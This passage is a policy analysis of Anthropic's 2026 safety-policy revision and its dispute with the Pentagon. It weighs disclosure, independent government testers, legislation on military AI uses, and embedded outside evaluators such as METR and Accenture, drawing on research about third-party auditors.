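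The revision does not look much like a concession to the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for surveillance and weapons without contractual limits. The scaling policy governs when Anthropic may develop and release its models, and changing it gave the Pentagon neither of those uses. Two days after the revision, Anthropic refused Hegseth's actual demand. The company had received his ultimatum on the day of the revision, so it could not have written the new policy in response, although it had known for months that the Pentagon was unhappy.

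No public email, court filing or statement shows that the Pentagon asked for the revision or that Anthropic offered it. The dispute may still have had an indirect influence, because a company in a damaging fight with the government may feel less able to keep a promise that could also stop its research. Early drafts would help to settle this. If the pause promise was already missing from a draft written before the Pentagon's September 2025 demand, the dispute did not cause its removal. The question would remain open if the promise disappeared in February.

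On the evidence so far, Anthropic's revision of its safety rules was probably independent of the Pentagon as a customer. It was not independent of the government more broadly, because Anthropic said it was responding to the lack of federal action on safety. Anthropic also said it was responding to the market, and no reform of government purchasing would stop a company from relaxing a safety rule to keep up with faster-moving rivals.

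### Disclosure and separate testers

Changes that begin with user reports or joint development happen without public notice, so the natural remedy is to publish them. A developer could list how the government version of its model differs from the commercial one, give the reason for each difference, and report both versions' refusal rates. For example, it could write that the government version answers questions about explosives found at a crime scene because investigators need the answers, but still refuses to design a bomb.

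The Pentagon would object that enemies could learn what its models will and won't do. A developer could address much of this objection by describing categories instead of individual prompts and by publishing after a delay. GSA's drafts already require vendors to tell the government within seven days when they weaken a model's safety guardrails, but they do not require anyone to tell the public when a government asks for weaker guardrails.

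A department that wants a tool also decides whether the tool works. Disclosure does not address this conflict of interest, but separate testers would. The Pentagon already has an office for this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created to judge new weapons independently of the officials who buy them. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would have this office check that autonomous systems work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office might remain formally independent and report everything it finds, but find much less.

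The civilian testers have a different problem, because their parent departments also buy AI or promote its use. Congress could give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation its own budget and a duty to publish, and Parliament could do the same for the British institute. Both legislatures could also state that a purchasing dispute does not interrupt safety tests. A single sentence saying so in Trump's February order would have removed the doubt about whether officials could keep testing Claude.

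### Legislation on permitted uses

Congress could tighten every "any lawful use" contract at once by restricting what the law allows. No company would then have to choose between its own limits on use and its government contracts. A new law would also answer the objection that executives should not set these limits in a democracy, since legislators would have set them.

The Senate committee's draft does this for weapons to some extent. It would require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though AI could still help choose nuclear targets. Liang finds the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than rival bills by other Democrats. The draft therefore does least about domestic surveillance, where Anthropic's complaint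 that the law had fallen behind was most persuasive.

Congress has moved slowly. The House passed its version of the defence bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate eight days earlier because of disagreements over Iran and spending. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add robust limits.

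A separate bipartisan bill deals with security at the developers themselves. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a plan for reporting requirements and voluntary guidance. Large AI contractors would have to report on staff vetting and protection against theft, and warn the Pentagon of acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers, but the bill would not limit what the Pentagon may do. The bill's rules on insider threats could make developers more suspicious of employees who talk to outsiders about safety, unless Congress protects those conversations.

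None of this stops an official from threatening to exclude a company. The best protection would be a right to see the accusation and answer it before the exclusion takes effect, except in a real emergency. Anthropic's request for a rehearing quotes the D.C. Circuit's majority as finding that earlier notice "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Even if that is true, a written answer from the company would have given other officials and Congress a chance to see the weaknesses in his reasons.

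### The evaluators promised in September 2026

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would give outside evaluators a place inside their companies.

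Anthropic has given the most detail about its outside evaluators. Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have company laptops and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Evaluators with narrower access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

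The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is weaker. Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies also already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the laboratory. Accenture also sells a great deal to federal agencies, so it could have reason to please both Anthropic and Anthropic's government customers.

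Research on auditors supports the evaluators' complaint. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

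AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund that assigns evaluators and pays for some repeat tests. The comparison is limited because a smokestack reading has a right answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the test settings. Even a well-funded, independent evaluator could therefore be wrong about how a model will behave in a war.

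Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

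The new arrangements have a large gap for government customers. Anthropic may ask METR to remove customer data from its reports. METR can tell readers that it has removed something and whether it agrees with the reason, but an agency's prompts, complaints and test results could all count as customer data, and much of this material is also classified. To find out whether a request from the Pentagon had changed a model for the wrong reasons, an evaluator would need security clearances, access to Anthropic's correspondence with the Pentagon, and permission from both to publish at least its conclusion.
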